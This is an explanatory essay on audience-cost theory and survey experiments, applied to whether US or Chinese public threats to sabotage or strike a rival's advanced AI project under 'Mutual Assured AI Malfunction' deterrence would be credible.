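# Audience costs and the credibility of public threats against foreign AI projects

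## Why a threat against a rival's AI project is hard to believe

An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers at home after publicly threatening another state and then backing down. The idea comes from the study of international crises. Governments gain by exaggerating how far they are prepared to go, and audience costs are one explanation for why others ever believe their threats. On this account, voters, legislators or party colleagues punish a leader who fails to keep his word, which gives a rival some reason to take a public threat seriously.

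Since 2025, several writers on security have predicted that the United States and China will restrain each other's most advanced AI projects by threatening to sabotage or destroy them, or have recommended that they do so. Here, the threatener is the state that makes such a threat, and the target is the state whose project is in danger. Because both states have nuclear weapons, the threat is frightening but also hard to believe.

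### Why a state might threaten

Much of this debate concerns Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The proposal addresses superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every kind of mental work. A state that built such a system alone might overpower every rival if it kept control of the system, or endanger everyone if it lost control. Other governments therefore have reason to stop the project early. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists the means that MAIM envisages, which escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and finally physical attack. If every government expects its own project to be stopped in these ways, none has much to gain from racing. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that this standoff is the default and that policy should make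 it more stable.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is named after Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side refrains from attacking for fear of retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threatener would disable a rival's AI project before it matures, rather than wait to retaliate against an attack. They name one development that would warrant disruption, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and a small lead could quickly become decisive. They also judged the projects easy to disrupt, because most laboratories had lax security and the data centers were too large and hot to bury easily.

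Critics dispute much of this, including how much power superintelligence would confer. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI is unlikely to free any state from vulnerability to nuclear attack. A country facing a perfect missile shield could, for instance, smuggle small warheads into its rival's cities. If Fearon is right, states have less reason to attack a rival's data centers than it seems, and doing so is just as dangerous. But in the same volume, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. Their beliefs may well differ, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in *Superintelligence and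 the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

The idea of using force has already entered American policy debate. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes on the US-China contest over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human performance across a wide variety of tasks. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins 2026) reported Stokes's view that the United States should start considering strikes on Chinese data centers. But an analyst's report doesn't commit a president to anything, and the difficulty begins when a president tries to commit to using force.

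### The problem of belief

MAIM is attractive largely because it might work without anyone having to attack. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary of *Superintelligence Strategy*, the threat of intervention alone could be enough to deter a rival. But the threat can deter a rival only if the rival believes it.

In 1956, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between two kinds of threat. Some describe what the threatener would want to do anyway, such as fighting back if attacked. Others announce an act that would hurt both sides and that the threatener would not want to carry out when the time came. Schelling's example is a driver who threatens to ram any car that does not give way. MAIM contains threats of both kinds. States already hack one another routinely, so a target would readily believe that a rival would try to corrupt a training run. A threat to launch missiles at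 a nuclear power's territory is harder to believe. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney expects that China would fear fierce retaliation and possible escalation if it struck American data centers, and notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflict.

American strategists faced this problem in the 1950s. In 1954 the Eisenhower administration announced that it would answer even minor aggression against its allies with general nuclear war. Reiter (2025) recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that this policy left a choice between suicide and surrender, and an adversary could guess which a president would prefer. The AI case may be harder in one respect, because an AI project grows gradually, whereas an invasion is an obvious event. Delaney suggests that the leading state could expand its computing capacity and training runs in steps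 too small to seem worth a war.

The target of a threat cannot directly observe the threatener's resolve, the term scholars of crises use for a state's willingness to fight over an issue. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to end its independence might fight rather than wait, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) allows that adversaries could accept the risk of nuclear war. If the target knew that the threatener felt this way, it would need no further reason to believe the threat. But a government has the same reason to say it would fight whether or not it would, so the target must allow for a bluff. It must also allow for a leader who is sincere today but gives way later. Delaney thinks that Washington might mistake a sincere Chinese threat for a bluff, because China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action.

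Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 percent that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that China would then act, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give roughly a one in four chance that MAIM correctly describes what would happen. The figures are one analyst's guesses, but two of the three are about what a government would do under threat of war, so the result depends heavily on such judgments.

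The hard-to-believe threats may also become the only ones left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that if developers make their systems very resistant to hacking and sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on missile attack. They call this situation dangerously unstable.

### Binding oneself

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) argues that a bargainer can make his position believable, and gain from it, by destroying his own freedom to retreat. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Announcing that he will go no higher convinces nobody, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see that he would rather walk away, so the seller's best course is to accept $16,000. If the bet were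 only $2,000, the buyer would still come out ahead at any price below $18,000, and a shrewd seller would hold out for close to that.

Leaders cannot place bets of this kind, but they can risk their standing with their own people. Schelling's example is a union official who tells the members before wage talks that the company can afford $2 an hour and that only an incompetent negotiator would settle for much less. Management offers $1.60. The official might privately be content with that, but he could now lose his position by accepting it, and the managers know this. Schelling observed that national representatives often seem to do the same when they make public statements that rouse opinion at home against any concession. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a later reminiscence, he recalled continually seeing the idea in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

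The penalty that the official would face from his members is an audience cost. The term became standard in international relations after *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) built a formal model around it. It means the domestic political penalty for threatening publicly and then backing down, beyond the penalty for losing the dispute itself. Imagine that an American president publicly warns China to halt a training run, China carries on, and the president does nothing. Some voters will be angry that China is pulling ahead, but they would have been just as angry with a president who had kept quiet. The audience cost includes only their additional anger at the abandoned threat.

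Damage to a state's reputation abroad is separate from political damage to its leader at home. After such a retreat, foreign governments might discount the president's next warning, and the wish to avoid this could also lead a leader to carry out a threat, even in a country with almost no public opinion. Reiter uses "audience costs" for both domestic and international damage, but the narrower, domestic sense is the useful one for asking whether politics at home can make a threat credible. The two kinds of damage can overlap, since citizens may punish a retreat because they think it has embarrassed the country.

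Schelling saw from the start that self-binding is dangerous. If both sides do it at once, neither can give way. If the opponent has already committed himself, the threat comes too late to deter him and only makes the mutual damage certain. This could plausibly happen with AI. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump proclaiming that whoever wins AI wins, and promising that the United States will stay ahead of China. A leader who has told his public this would find it awkward to halt at Beijing's demand. Reiter argues more broadly, from the Cold War record, that some ways of tying one's hands would work, and that leaders avoid them for that very reason because they dread being dragged into the wrong war.

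### Five links

For an audience cost to make a threat against an AI project believable, five things have to be true together.

1. **The threat is public and clear.** People at home must know what the leader promised and what happened afterward. Schelling warned that secrecy at either end makes the device useless, which rules it out for private warnings and for much covert sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja defend some vagueness about which AI developments would provoke an attack, on the ground that ambiguity can deter too. It may, but voters cannot easily convict a leader of retreating from a line that he never drew.

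2. **People at home would punish a retreat.** Union members who dread a strike may quietly forgive the official who settles for $1.60. Citizens who dread nuclear war may be just as forgiving, and Delaney doubts that the American public places much weight on winning a decisive advantage in AI.

3. **The leader cannot talk his way out.** Anyone who gives way looks for an excuse, preferably a new reading of the original commitment, and Schelling noted that an opponent who wants the concession will help to supply one. AI offers plenty of material. Even the point at which AI research becomes self-accelerating is fuzzy, so a president could say that the target had not yet crossed the line.

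4. **The penalty is large enough.** A leader who backs down bears the harm of letting the rival's project continue and the audience cost on top. Together these must outweigh the cost of carrying out the threat. For a cyberattack the gap to fill may be small or nonexistent. For a missile strike, the fear of losing office would have to help tip the balance against the fear of nuclear war.

5. **The target sees all this.** A seller who has never heard of the buyer's bet will hold out for $19,000, and the buyer will lose the house. In the same way, China's leaders would have to understand what an American president risked with American voters, and Washington would have to judge what a Chinese leader risked within the Communist Party and with the Chinese public. If the target misses the penalty, the threatener has given up his freedom to retreat and gained nothing for it.

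A chain like this is less likely to hold than any one of its links. If each of the five links had an 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about one time in three. A threat can still succeed without them if the target is convinced for other reasons that the threatener would rather fight than live with a rival's superintelligence. Audience costs matter when the target isn't already convinced. The following sections test the links that audience costs depend on, starting with the theory that connects them.

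## How a public threat is supposed to bind a leader

Schelling's buyer binds himself with one act, placing a bet, but an international crisis can run for weeks while each government watches the other for signs of weakness. Fearon therefore modeled such a crisis in 1994 as a war of attrition, which continues until one side gives up or attacks. Most of what later writers expect from audience costs comes from this model, as do some less welcome results.

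### Attack, back down or escalate

In Fearon's model, two leaders want the same prize. At every moment each can attack, back down, or escalate by letting the public confrontation continue. Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, restates the payoffs. If either side attacks, the crisis ends in war. If one leader backs down first, the other takes the prize, and the leader who backed down incurs an audience cost that depends on how long the confrontation has lasted. For simplicity, Fearon assumed that this cost rises at a steady rate, which may differ between the two countries.

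War would leave both leaders worse off than if the dispute had never arisen. Each leader knows his own net loss from war, meaning his expected losses minus his expected gains, but he knows only the range within which the other's lies. A leader with a smaller net loss has greater resolve.

On the first day of a confrontation, a leader who backs down loses only the prize, so any leader would rather back down than fight. Each further week raises his audience cost, the penalty for backing down, but doesn't change his net cost of war. If his net cost of war is 2 and his audience cost grows by 1 a week, the two are equal after two weeks. Beyond this point, called lock-in, he would rather attack than back down. A leader who expects war to go badly reaches lock-in much later, or never.

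Leaders who dread war tend to back down early, before their audience costs grow large, so the longer a rival holds out, the more likely he is to be willing to fight. In Fearon's solution, this sorting ends at a definite time, called the horizon. Every leader who will ever back down has done so by then, and those who remain have audience costs greater than their net cost of war.

An example with invented numbers shows why audience costs that rise quickly help a leader. Suppose that each leader's net cost of war is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, and that the prize is worth 4.5 to both. One leader's audience costs grow by 2 a week and the other's by 1. In the model, the horizon is then three weeks. By then the first leader faces an audience cost of 6, so he stays to the end if his net cost of war is below 6, a 60 percent chance. The second faces an audience cost of only 3,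 so his chance of staying is 30 percent. The second leader can work this out on the first day, and in three cases out of ten he gives way immediately.

Fearon's general result is that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. The visible balance of military power and visible stakes have no direct effect on who backs down once the crisis is under way, because both leaders took them into account before entering it.

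With these numbers, neither leader quits by the horizon in 18 percent of cases, and the two go to war. On the first day, each would have given up the prize rather than fight for it, but each held on because the other might quit first. By the time they learned that neither would, retreat had become worse than war for both.

Slantchev's *Military Threats* (2011) describes a similar case in the border dispute between India and China. In 1959 Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru had to disclose his correspondence with Beijing to the Indian Parliament. He presented the dispute as a matter of national honor and repeatedly assured the public that the army could throw the Chinese out, though he knew that India could not win such a fight. The opposition then asked why he had not done so, and any move toward negotiation brought charges of appeasement. The Chinese government took his commitment seriously,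 as the theory predicts. It lost hope of a negotiated border and attacked in October 1962.

### One threat in numbers

The same reasoning applies to a single threat against an AI project, again with invented figures. A leader loses 4 if he lives with a rival's project and 6 if he strikes it, counting the danger of retaliation. If he threatens publicly and then retreats, the project goes ahead and he loses 4 plus an audience cost, *a*. If the target gives up its project, he loses nothing.

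A leader who has made no threat prefers living with the project to striking it. Once he has made a threat and the target has defied it, he loses 6 by striking and 4 + *a* by retreating. The threat therefore locks him into striking only if *a* is above 2.

If the audience cost is 1, the leader would retreat if defied and lose 5, so his threat is a bluff. It may still be worth making. If the target yields with probability *p*, the leader loses 5 × (1 − *p*) on average by bluffing. When *p* is above 0.2, this is less than the 4 he loses by staying silent.

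With an audience cost of 3, the leader would lose 7 by retreating and 6 by striking, so he would strike. A threat now loses him 6 × (1 − *p*) on average, which is better than silence when *p*, the target's chance of yielding, is above one third. He is more careful about threatening than before, because a defied threat now ends in a strike he never wanted to launch. But he will still make the threat if the target has a 40 percent chance of yielding, and accept a 60 percent chance of having to attack.

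A target that knew all these numbers would defy the first threat, because it would expect the leader to back down. That bluff works only if the target thinks the leader may have less to fear from a strike than the leader really does. The second threat works even on a target that knows the numbers, provided it would rather lose the project than be attacked, because it knows that a strike will follow if it refuses.

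The example favors the theory by assuming that a strike is only 50 percent more costly than living with the project. If the risk of nuclear war raised the cost of striking to 60, the audience cost would have to exceed 56, fourteen times the harm of the rival project, for the leader to prefer carrying out his threat.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

Raising the price of retreat is only one way to send a costly signal. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) compared it with sinking costs, where a leader pays something up front, for example by mobilizing troops, and cannot get it back. In both games the threatener chooses how large a signal to send, the target decides whether to yield, and a threatener who meets defiance then chooses between fighting and retreating. They differ only in when the leader pays. In the terms of the example, with *m* for the up-front cost, he pays:

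| Outcome | Tying hands | Sinking costs |
|---|---|---|
| No threat; the project goes ahead | 4 | 4 |
| Threat; the target yields | 0 | *m* |
| Threat; the target defies it and the leader retreats | 4 + *a* | 4 + *m* |
| Threat; the target defies it and the leader strikes | 6 | 6 + *m* |

The leader bears the up-front cost whether he strikes or retreats, so it cannot affect that choice. Retreat is still better for him by 2, however much he has spent. Sinking costs can reveal resolve that a leader already has, while tying hands can also give resolve to a leader who lacked it.

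To see which gives the higher payoff, suppose that cautious and bold leaders are equally common. A strike lowers the cautious leader's payoff by 6, as before, and the bold leader's by only 3. Suppose also that the target yields half the time when it believes a threat. Neither game allows a surprise strike, though a real bold leader might well prefer one.

If both leaders can make a public threat that carries an audience cost of 3 for backing down, both would strike when defied, and both gain by threatening. The cautious leader expects to lose 3 and the bold one 1.5, whereas either would lose 4 by staying silent.

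If the leaders can only sink costs, the cautious one would retreat when defied, so any signal from him would be a bluff. The bold leader therefore has to sink an amount, *m*, large enough to make bluffing unprofitable. A bluffer would lose *m* for certain and another 4 half the time, for an expected loss of *m* + 2. The cautious leader loses 4 by keeping quiet, so *m* must be at least 2 to deter him from bluffing. At *m* = 2, the bold leader expects to lose 3.5 in all, slightly less than he would by keeping quiet.

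Leaders bear an average cost of 2.25 when they can tie their hands and 3.75 when they can only sink costs. But tying hands also makes a strike twice as likely, because both kinds of leader make threats and half of those threats meet defiance. Fearon reached the same two conclusions in general form. Tying hands costs nothing unless the leader retreats, so leaders who would have stayed silent rather than sink costs are willing to tie their hands, and some of them end up at war.

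He also found that nobody bluffs in either game in equilibrium, where each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's. When leaders can tie their hands, one who means to strike can accept any penalty for retreating because he will never incur it, so he raises the penalty until bluffers are unwilling to match it. A third leader, for example, would lose 12 by striking and 4 by saying nothing. With an audience cost of 3, he would retreat if defied and lose 7. If the target yields half the time, he loses 3.5 on average by bluffing, so the bluff is worth trying. With an audience cost of 5, he would lose 4.5 on average, so he says nothing.

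Leaders do sometimes bluff, which Fearon acknowledged as a puzzle for the theory. Slantchev offers a likely reason. The theory rules out bluffing only if leaders can make the penalty for backing down as large as they like. If the penalty is capped, leaders who mean their threats may be unable to raise it high enough to deter bluffers from making the same threats.

Pure sunk costs are also hard to find. Slantchev suggests one case, the American nuclear missiles in Western Europe during the Cold War, which were expensive to keep there and would hardly have changed the result of an all-out nuclear war. Most military preparations cost money but also improve the odds of winning, so they make fighting more attractive instead of making retreat more painful. In the example, a government that found a way to disable a data center at a cost of 3 would not need an audience cost.

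### Five premises

In *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, Slantchev (2012) reduced Fearon's 1994 theory to five premises. Fearon assumed all five, and his conclusions may depend on each of them.

1. A leader who backs down suffers a cost beyond the loss of the stakes.
2. This cost rises as the crisis escalates.
3. It can become so large that war is preferable to conceding.
4. Leaders have no other means of coercing the opponent.
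5. Trying to coerce the opponent does not make it costlier for him to concede.

The list does not include elections or parliaments. Fearon offered the idea that democratic leaders face higher audience costs as a "plausible working hypothesis", though readers often take the theory to show that democracies make more credible threats. The model shows what follows if one side's audience costs rise faster, but whether that side will be the democracy is an empirical question.

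The third premise matters most for threats between nuclear powers. Fearon himself noted that it is demanding, and Slantchev thinks it takes a heroic assumption to weigh something as vague as national honor against the death and destruction of a war. Leaders can also be punished politically for fighting. Slantchev cites research by Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans, who found that leaders are about as likely to lose office after a war as after a crisis, and that those who lose office after losing a war fare much worse. The penalty for retreating therefore binds a leader only to the extent that it exceeds the penalty for fighting. If the leader in the example would lose 2 units of domestic support just for striking a data center, the audience cost would have to be above 4 to commit him to the strike.

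Survey evidence casts doubt on the second premise. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Michael Tomz's experiments found higher audience costs when a country backed down after fighting had begun, but no evidence that a display of force beforehand raised them. If so, a president could not raise audience costs step by step while the crisis was still peaceful, which is when leaders in Fearon's model do it.

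The fourth is plainly false in the real world, since governments also talk in private and move troops. They can also frighten each other with the risk of an accident. Soviet fighters flew dangerously close to Western transport planes during the Berlin airlift of 1948–49, and one collision killed everyone on board a British aircraft. Moscow could exert pressure this way without deciding to shoot. A state could do much the same to an AI project by probing its networks or patrolling near its power supply, and an audience cost would then be only one of several sources of pressure.

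As for the fifth, a public threat may humiliate a target that gives in. Slantchev credits Shuhei Kurizaki with modeling this possibility. A Chinese leader who might have quietly slowed a training run could find it impossible to do so after an American president demanded it on television. In the example, that would make the target less likely to yield, perhaps lowering the chance below the one third at which the threat was worth making. Both leaders would then be like the pair who reached the horizon together.

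Fearon's model also covers only a single crisis. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, by Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), models disputes that can recur. In that model, a country may accept a large audience cost today only if it expects the peace that follows to last. A dispute over AI would probably recur with each new generation of systems. On this reasoning, leaders on both sides would be less inclined to back down than a single-crisis model implies.

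### Why punish a prudent retreat?

The other premises depend on the first, which Fearon defended only informally. He suggested that if citizens could write a contract for the person who conducts their foreign policy, they would want it to penalize escalating a crisis and then backing down. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz questioned why sensible voters would punish a leader for bluffing when bluffing is sometimes the best strategy. His objection is stronger after the bluff has failed, when the only alternative to retreat is war.

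Alastair Smith's *International Crises and Domestic Politics* (1998) explains the penalty for backing down in terms of competence. Voters cannot directly observe how able their leader is, but an able leader can carry out a threat more easily. A leader who makes a threat and then drops it is therefore likely to be less able, which gives voters good reason to replace him. They punish him for incompetence rather than dishonesty, and may still be glad that there was no war. The weakness of this explanation is that voters may see backing away from a strike on a nuclear power as good judgment instead, in which case the penalty disappears.

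Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, asked how citizens could learn whether a policy was bad. Governments and their opponents both have reasons to mislead them. When these were the only sources of information, audience costs arose only under restrictive conditions, and not in full democracies or autocracies. Adding news media let democratic leaders generate them, to a degree that depended on how well the law protected the media from political manipulation. A leader who can control how the crisis is reported can escape the penalty, so he cannot use it to bind himself.

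Fearon's imaginary contract remained an intuition until Ashworth and Ramsay (2022), in *The accountability of politicians in international crises*, worked out what the best such contract would contain. In their model, a leader may keep the status quo or demand more from a foreign state, which can respond with an offer or with war. The leader has some private information about the chances of winning and bears less of the cost of fighting than ordinary citizens. Citizens care only about what the country ends up with and what a war would cost them, not about whether the leader is consistent. They decide in advance how likely they are to keep the leader in office after each outcome.

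Citizens should always treat a leader worse for starting a crisis and then settling than for staying out of it. A foreign government makes generous offers if it believes that only leaders with good odds of winning start crises. Those offers tempt leaders with poor odds to start one too. Making it politically damaging to settle removes the temptation. To this extent Fearon's intuition was right, and Schultz's objection about the poker player can be answered, because citizens may gain from discouraging bluffs even though some bluffs succeed.

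Lock-in depends instead on how citizens treat a leader who settles compared with one who fights, and the best rule depends on how much harm a war would do. If it would do little, citizens should treat the leader who settles better, to restrain a leader who is too ready to send others to fight. If it would do a great deal, they should treat the leader who settles worse. The foreign government then knows that the leader cannot accept a poor offer, so it makes one good enough to accept, avoiding a war.

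A conflict between nuclear powers surely counts as costly, so the model gives some support to the idea that citizens would benefit from binding their leader. But this benefit depends on citizens sticking to the rule. In the model, all leaders are equally able, and citizens lose nothing by dismissing one afterward. Real voters have to consider who would take over and what else is at stake in the election. They would also have to be willing to favor a president who had started a catastrophic war over one who had avoided it. Experiments can test whether people respond in anything like this way.

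### When a stronger audience is a handicap

Even if citizens punish a leader for backing down, the leader may not gain from it. Özyurt kept the structure of Fearon's game but changed what the two sides are unsure about. Each leader now thinks the other might never back down, for reasons unrelated to the costs of war, such as a conviction that his legislature would never ratify a concession. An ordinary leader can pretend to be this type by holding out.

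A leader whose audience costs rise quickly loses a lot by waiting, so he will wait only if his opponent seems likely to quit soon. In equilibrium, the opponent, whose audience costs rise slowly, must therefore quit at a faster rate than the leader, so an opponent who stays in gains a reputation for never backing down more quickly than the leader does. If that reputation is fully established before audience costs reach the cost of war, the leader with the stronger domestic audience is at a disadvantage.

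Audience costs that rise faster help a leader when *v*/*w* is greater than *z*/(1 − *z*) and hurt when it is smaller, where *v* is the value of the prize, *w* is the net cost of war and *z* is the chance that a given leader is immovable. In the AI example, stopping the project is worth 4, and the net cost of a strike, which is the cost of striking minus the cost of living with the project, is 2. If the stakes were the same for both sides, the stronger audience would help unless each thought the other more than two-thirds likely to be immovable. If a strike cost 60, that threshold would fall to one in fifteen, because the worse the war, the less suspicion of stubbornness it takes to make a strong domestic audience a liability.

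Özyurt adds that the level of audience costs and their rate of increase have different effects. A leader always has the advantage if his penalty starts higher than his opponent's and rises no faster. The risk comes from a penalty that grows steeply as the crisis continues. A president who wanted to use audience costs would thus do better to stake his reputation at once on a single clear pledge than to issue a series of increasingly strong warnings.

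## Whether citizens punish empty threats: the survey experiments

Fearon's theory depends on how ordinary people judge a leader who threatens and then retreats. Scholars argued about this for years before anyone measured it. Fearon and Smith expected a penalty, while Schultz doubted that sensible voters would punish a bluff. *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009) records two further guesses, that voters might care only about how a crisis ends, or that they might even prefer a leader who tried and then conceded over one who conceded at once.

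### Why history is a poor guide

Past cases of leaders who backed down can understate how much citizens punish empty threats, because leaders choose when to back down with that punishment in mind. Suppose that retreating would lower a leader's approval by 30 points in eight crises out of ten, and by only 2 points in the other two. If the leader can foresee this, he will retreat only in the two mild cases. A historian who averaged the recorded retreats would put the penalty at 2 points, when the average over all ten crises is above 24. Scholars call this distortion a selection effect. It is largest where audience cost theory is most nearly right, because leaders who fear the penalty rarely back down and incur it.

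A statistician could in principle correct for the distortion, but Trager and Vavreck point out that this would require knowing how large a penalty each president expected, which is very hard to measure.

An experiment avoids the problem because the researcher, rather than the leader, decides who backs down. Each respondent reads a short story about a crisis, known as a vignette, in which the president either retreats or never gets involved. The researcher assigns the two versions at random, so with enough respondents the groups will be much alike in everything else, and a clear difference in their approval of the president must come from the story.

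### An invasion, a threat and a retreat

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) used a survey experiment to provide the first direct evidence of audience costs. In 2004, Michael Tomz, a political scientist at Stanford University, gave a short scenario over the internet to a nationally representative random sample of 1,127 American adults. They read that a country had sent its military to take over a neighbor. Tomz randomly varied the attacker's strength, aims and type of government, and whether the invasion would affect the safety and economy of the United States, so that the result would not depend on one peculiar crisis.

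Half the respondents then read that the president stayed out of the conflict. The other half read that he threatened to use force and did not carry out the threat. The attacker conquered its neighbor in both versions, so the comparison isolates the audience cost from any anger at the conquest itself.

Of those who read about a president who stayed out, 33 percent disapproved of how he had handled the situation, compared with 49 percent of those who read about a president who made an empty threat. The empty threat raised disapproval by 16 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 10 to 22 points.

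The penalty appeared under a wide range of background conditions, though its size varied with the power and interests at stake. It also appeared throughout the population, and was especially evident among politically active citizens, who have the most potential to influence policy. This matters for the theory because a leader can more easily ignore the displeasure of people who take no part in politics. Tomz had only preliminary evidence about why citizens impose the penalty, but it suggested that they care about the international reputation of their country or leader.

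The 16-point penalty applies when a president makes only a verbal threat and then backs down. Tomz found a larger penalty only when the president retreated after fighting had begun, so the 16-point figure is the relevant one for a threat against an AI project.

A penalty can restrain a leader only if he expects it. In the summer of 2006, Tomz and three students ran an experiment with 47 members of the British House of Commons, using nearly the same scenario but with a prime minister in place of the president. Among the 27 who considered an empty threat, 59 percent expected most British voters to disapprove, compared with 15 percent of the 20 who considered a prime minister who stayed out. This 44-point gap is not comparable to the 16 points in the American survey, because it measures politicians' expectations rather than lost voter support. With so few participants, the true gap could plausibly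 be anywhere from 19 to 66 points. But even the low end supports the idea that politicians anticipate a penalty, and in Britain members of Parliament can bring down a prime minister between elections.

### The same test in seven democracies

A single American survey from 2004, taken during the Iraq war, might reflect an unusual public mood. Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, ran an audience-cost experiment in seven democracies as part of a larger test of whether well-known findings about American opinion hold elsewhere. They adapted Kertzer and Brutger's 2016 American experiment, in which one country again invades another. The results below, from the paper's supplement, show how much lower on a seven-point scale respondents rated a leader who made an empty threat than one who stayed out.

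| Country | Respondents | Fall in approval (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1,951 | 0.91 |
| Brazil | 2,004 | 0.87 |
| Israel | 2,089 | 0.75 |
| Japan | 2,029 | 0.65 |
| United States | 2,012 | 0.64 |
| Nigeria | 2,079 | 0.52 |
| India | 2,019 | 0.29 |
| All seven | 14,183 | 0.66 |

The penalty appears in every country surveyed and is unlikely to be due to chance in any of them, but it is modest. Individual ratings typically differ from the average by almost two points, so an average fall of 0.66 is about a third of the normal spread of opinion. In India the fall is closer to a seventh. The American figure is less than half the 1.36 points that Kertzer and Brutger found with a sample of 451. Early experiments on small samples often overstate an effect, so the newer, larger study is probably the better guide to the American audience.

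Bassan-Nygate and colleagues recruited respondents through an online panel and matched them to each country's population only by age and gender. People who volunteer for online surveys may be unusual in other ways, so the researchers calculated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how different a population would have to be from each sample for the penalty for empty threats to disappear. Their demanding benchmark was 0.57, roughly the adjustment needed to make American workers on MTurk, an online marketplace for small tasks, resemble the national population. The penalty scored 0.84 in India and at least 0.98 in the other six countries, so it is fairly unlikely to be a product of who answered the survey. All seven countries are democracies, however, so the results are little guide to how the Chinese public would react.

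The leader who makes an empty threat has both threatened force and broken his word, while the other leader has done neither, so this comparison does not show which of the two people mind. A different experiment bears on whether they mind the broken word. In 2015, Levy and colleagues reported that citizens punish both a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it and one who promises to fight and then does not. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) repeated their experiment in the summer of 2021 and found a penalty only for the leader who backs out of a promise to fight.

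If the newer result is right, domestic opinion could help a president commit to striking a Chinese data center if China continues a training run, but not to sparing it if China stops. Beijing would need to believe both the threat and the assurance, because it gains nothing by halting the run if the strike may come anyway.

### Retreat compared with war

A leader compares how his approval would change if he retreated with how it would change if he fought, so a fall in approval after a retreat does not by itself commit him to fighting. Tomz did not measure how fighting would affect approval, and Trager and Vavreck set out to measure it in two experiments.

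Their first experiment, with 10,400 Americans in late 2006, tested whether the wording of a president's threat changes the penalty for not carrying it out. In every version, a foreign army invaded a smaller neighbor and the United States did nothing. The president's approval was 40 percent if he had said the country would stay out, 25 percent if he had said the United States "will not tolerate" the invasion, and 16 percent if he had said the American military would protect the smaller country. The vague threat therefore lowered his approval by 15 points and the specific one by 24.

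Disapproval changed more, rising from 25 percent for the president who stayed out to 46 percent after the vague threat and 61 percent after the specific one. Many people who would otherwise have had no opinion turned against him. Trager and Vavreck illustrate the difference between vague and specific threats with two real cases. George H. W. Bush declared that Iraq's aggression against Kuwait "will not stand", without saying what he would do about it. John F. Kennedy announced on television during the Cuban missile crisis that ships carrying offensive weapons to Cuba would be turned back, and anyone could have seen whether that happened.

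An American president who called Chinese superintelligence unacceptable would be making a vague threat, like Bush's. To make one as specific as Kennedy's, he would have to name a facility and say what the military would do to it. On these figures, the ambiguity that Hendrycks and Khoja defend would reduce the penalty for backing down by more than a third. The remaining penalty is still larger than one might expect for a threat that commits the president to no particular act.

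The second experiment, with 2,500 registered voters in October 2008, covered every way the crisis could end. In the scenarios where the president went to war, the campaign lasted twelve months and killed over 4,000 American troops, whether or not it drove the invader out.

| What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|
| Said the country would stay out, and did | 35% |
| Threatened, then backed down | 24% |
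| Threatened, fought and failed | 40% |
| Threatened, fought and succeeded | 55% |

Backing down was the worst choice for approval. Even a president certain to lose the war and 4,000 soldiers would have had 16 points more approval by fighting than by backing down. Both estimates are quite uncertain, at 17 to 30 percent approval for retreat and 33 to 47 percent for a lost war, but the ranges do not overlap. Slantchev considered it a heroic assumption that a leader could prefer war to conceding, but the assumption holds in this scenario if approval is the only measure.

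The broken threat accounts for 11 of the 16 points that separate retreat from a lost war. The other 5 come from respondents rating a president who fought and lost slightly above one who stayed out. That difference is too small to be sure of, but it does not point to a penalty for fighting. The gap between retreat and a successful war is 31 points, and the broken threat still accounts for only 11 of them.

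On these numbers, a threat changes the president's political incentive only if his approval after fighting would fall between 24 and 35 percent. He already has a political reason to fight if approval would be higher than that, and he does better to retreat and take the penalty if it would be lower. Both wars in the experiment were too popular to fall within this range. This reasoning assumes that people would judge a war the same way whether or not he had threatened it beforehand, which the experiment did not test.

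A war with China over a data center could easily be too unpopular for the public to hold a president to his threat. The imaginary war in the survey killed soldiers abroad, ended within a year and did no damage to the United States. If Chinese missiles had struck American cities, approval of the president who provoked them might well have fallen below 24 percent, and public opinion would then push him to abandon his threat. If China answered a strike with nothing worse than a cyberattack, the strike might be as popular as the wars in the table. The strength of the audience cost therefore depends on how people expect the target to retaliate, and the target has a good deal of control over that. By threatening terrible retaliation, Beijing could weaken an American president's commitment to his threat as well as frighten him.

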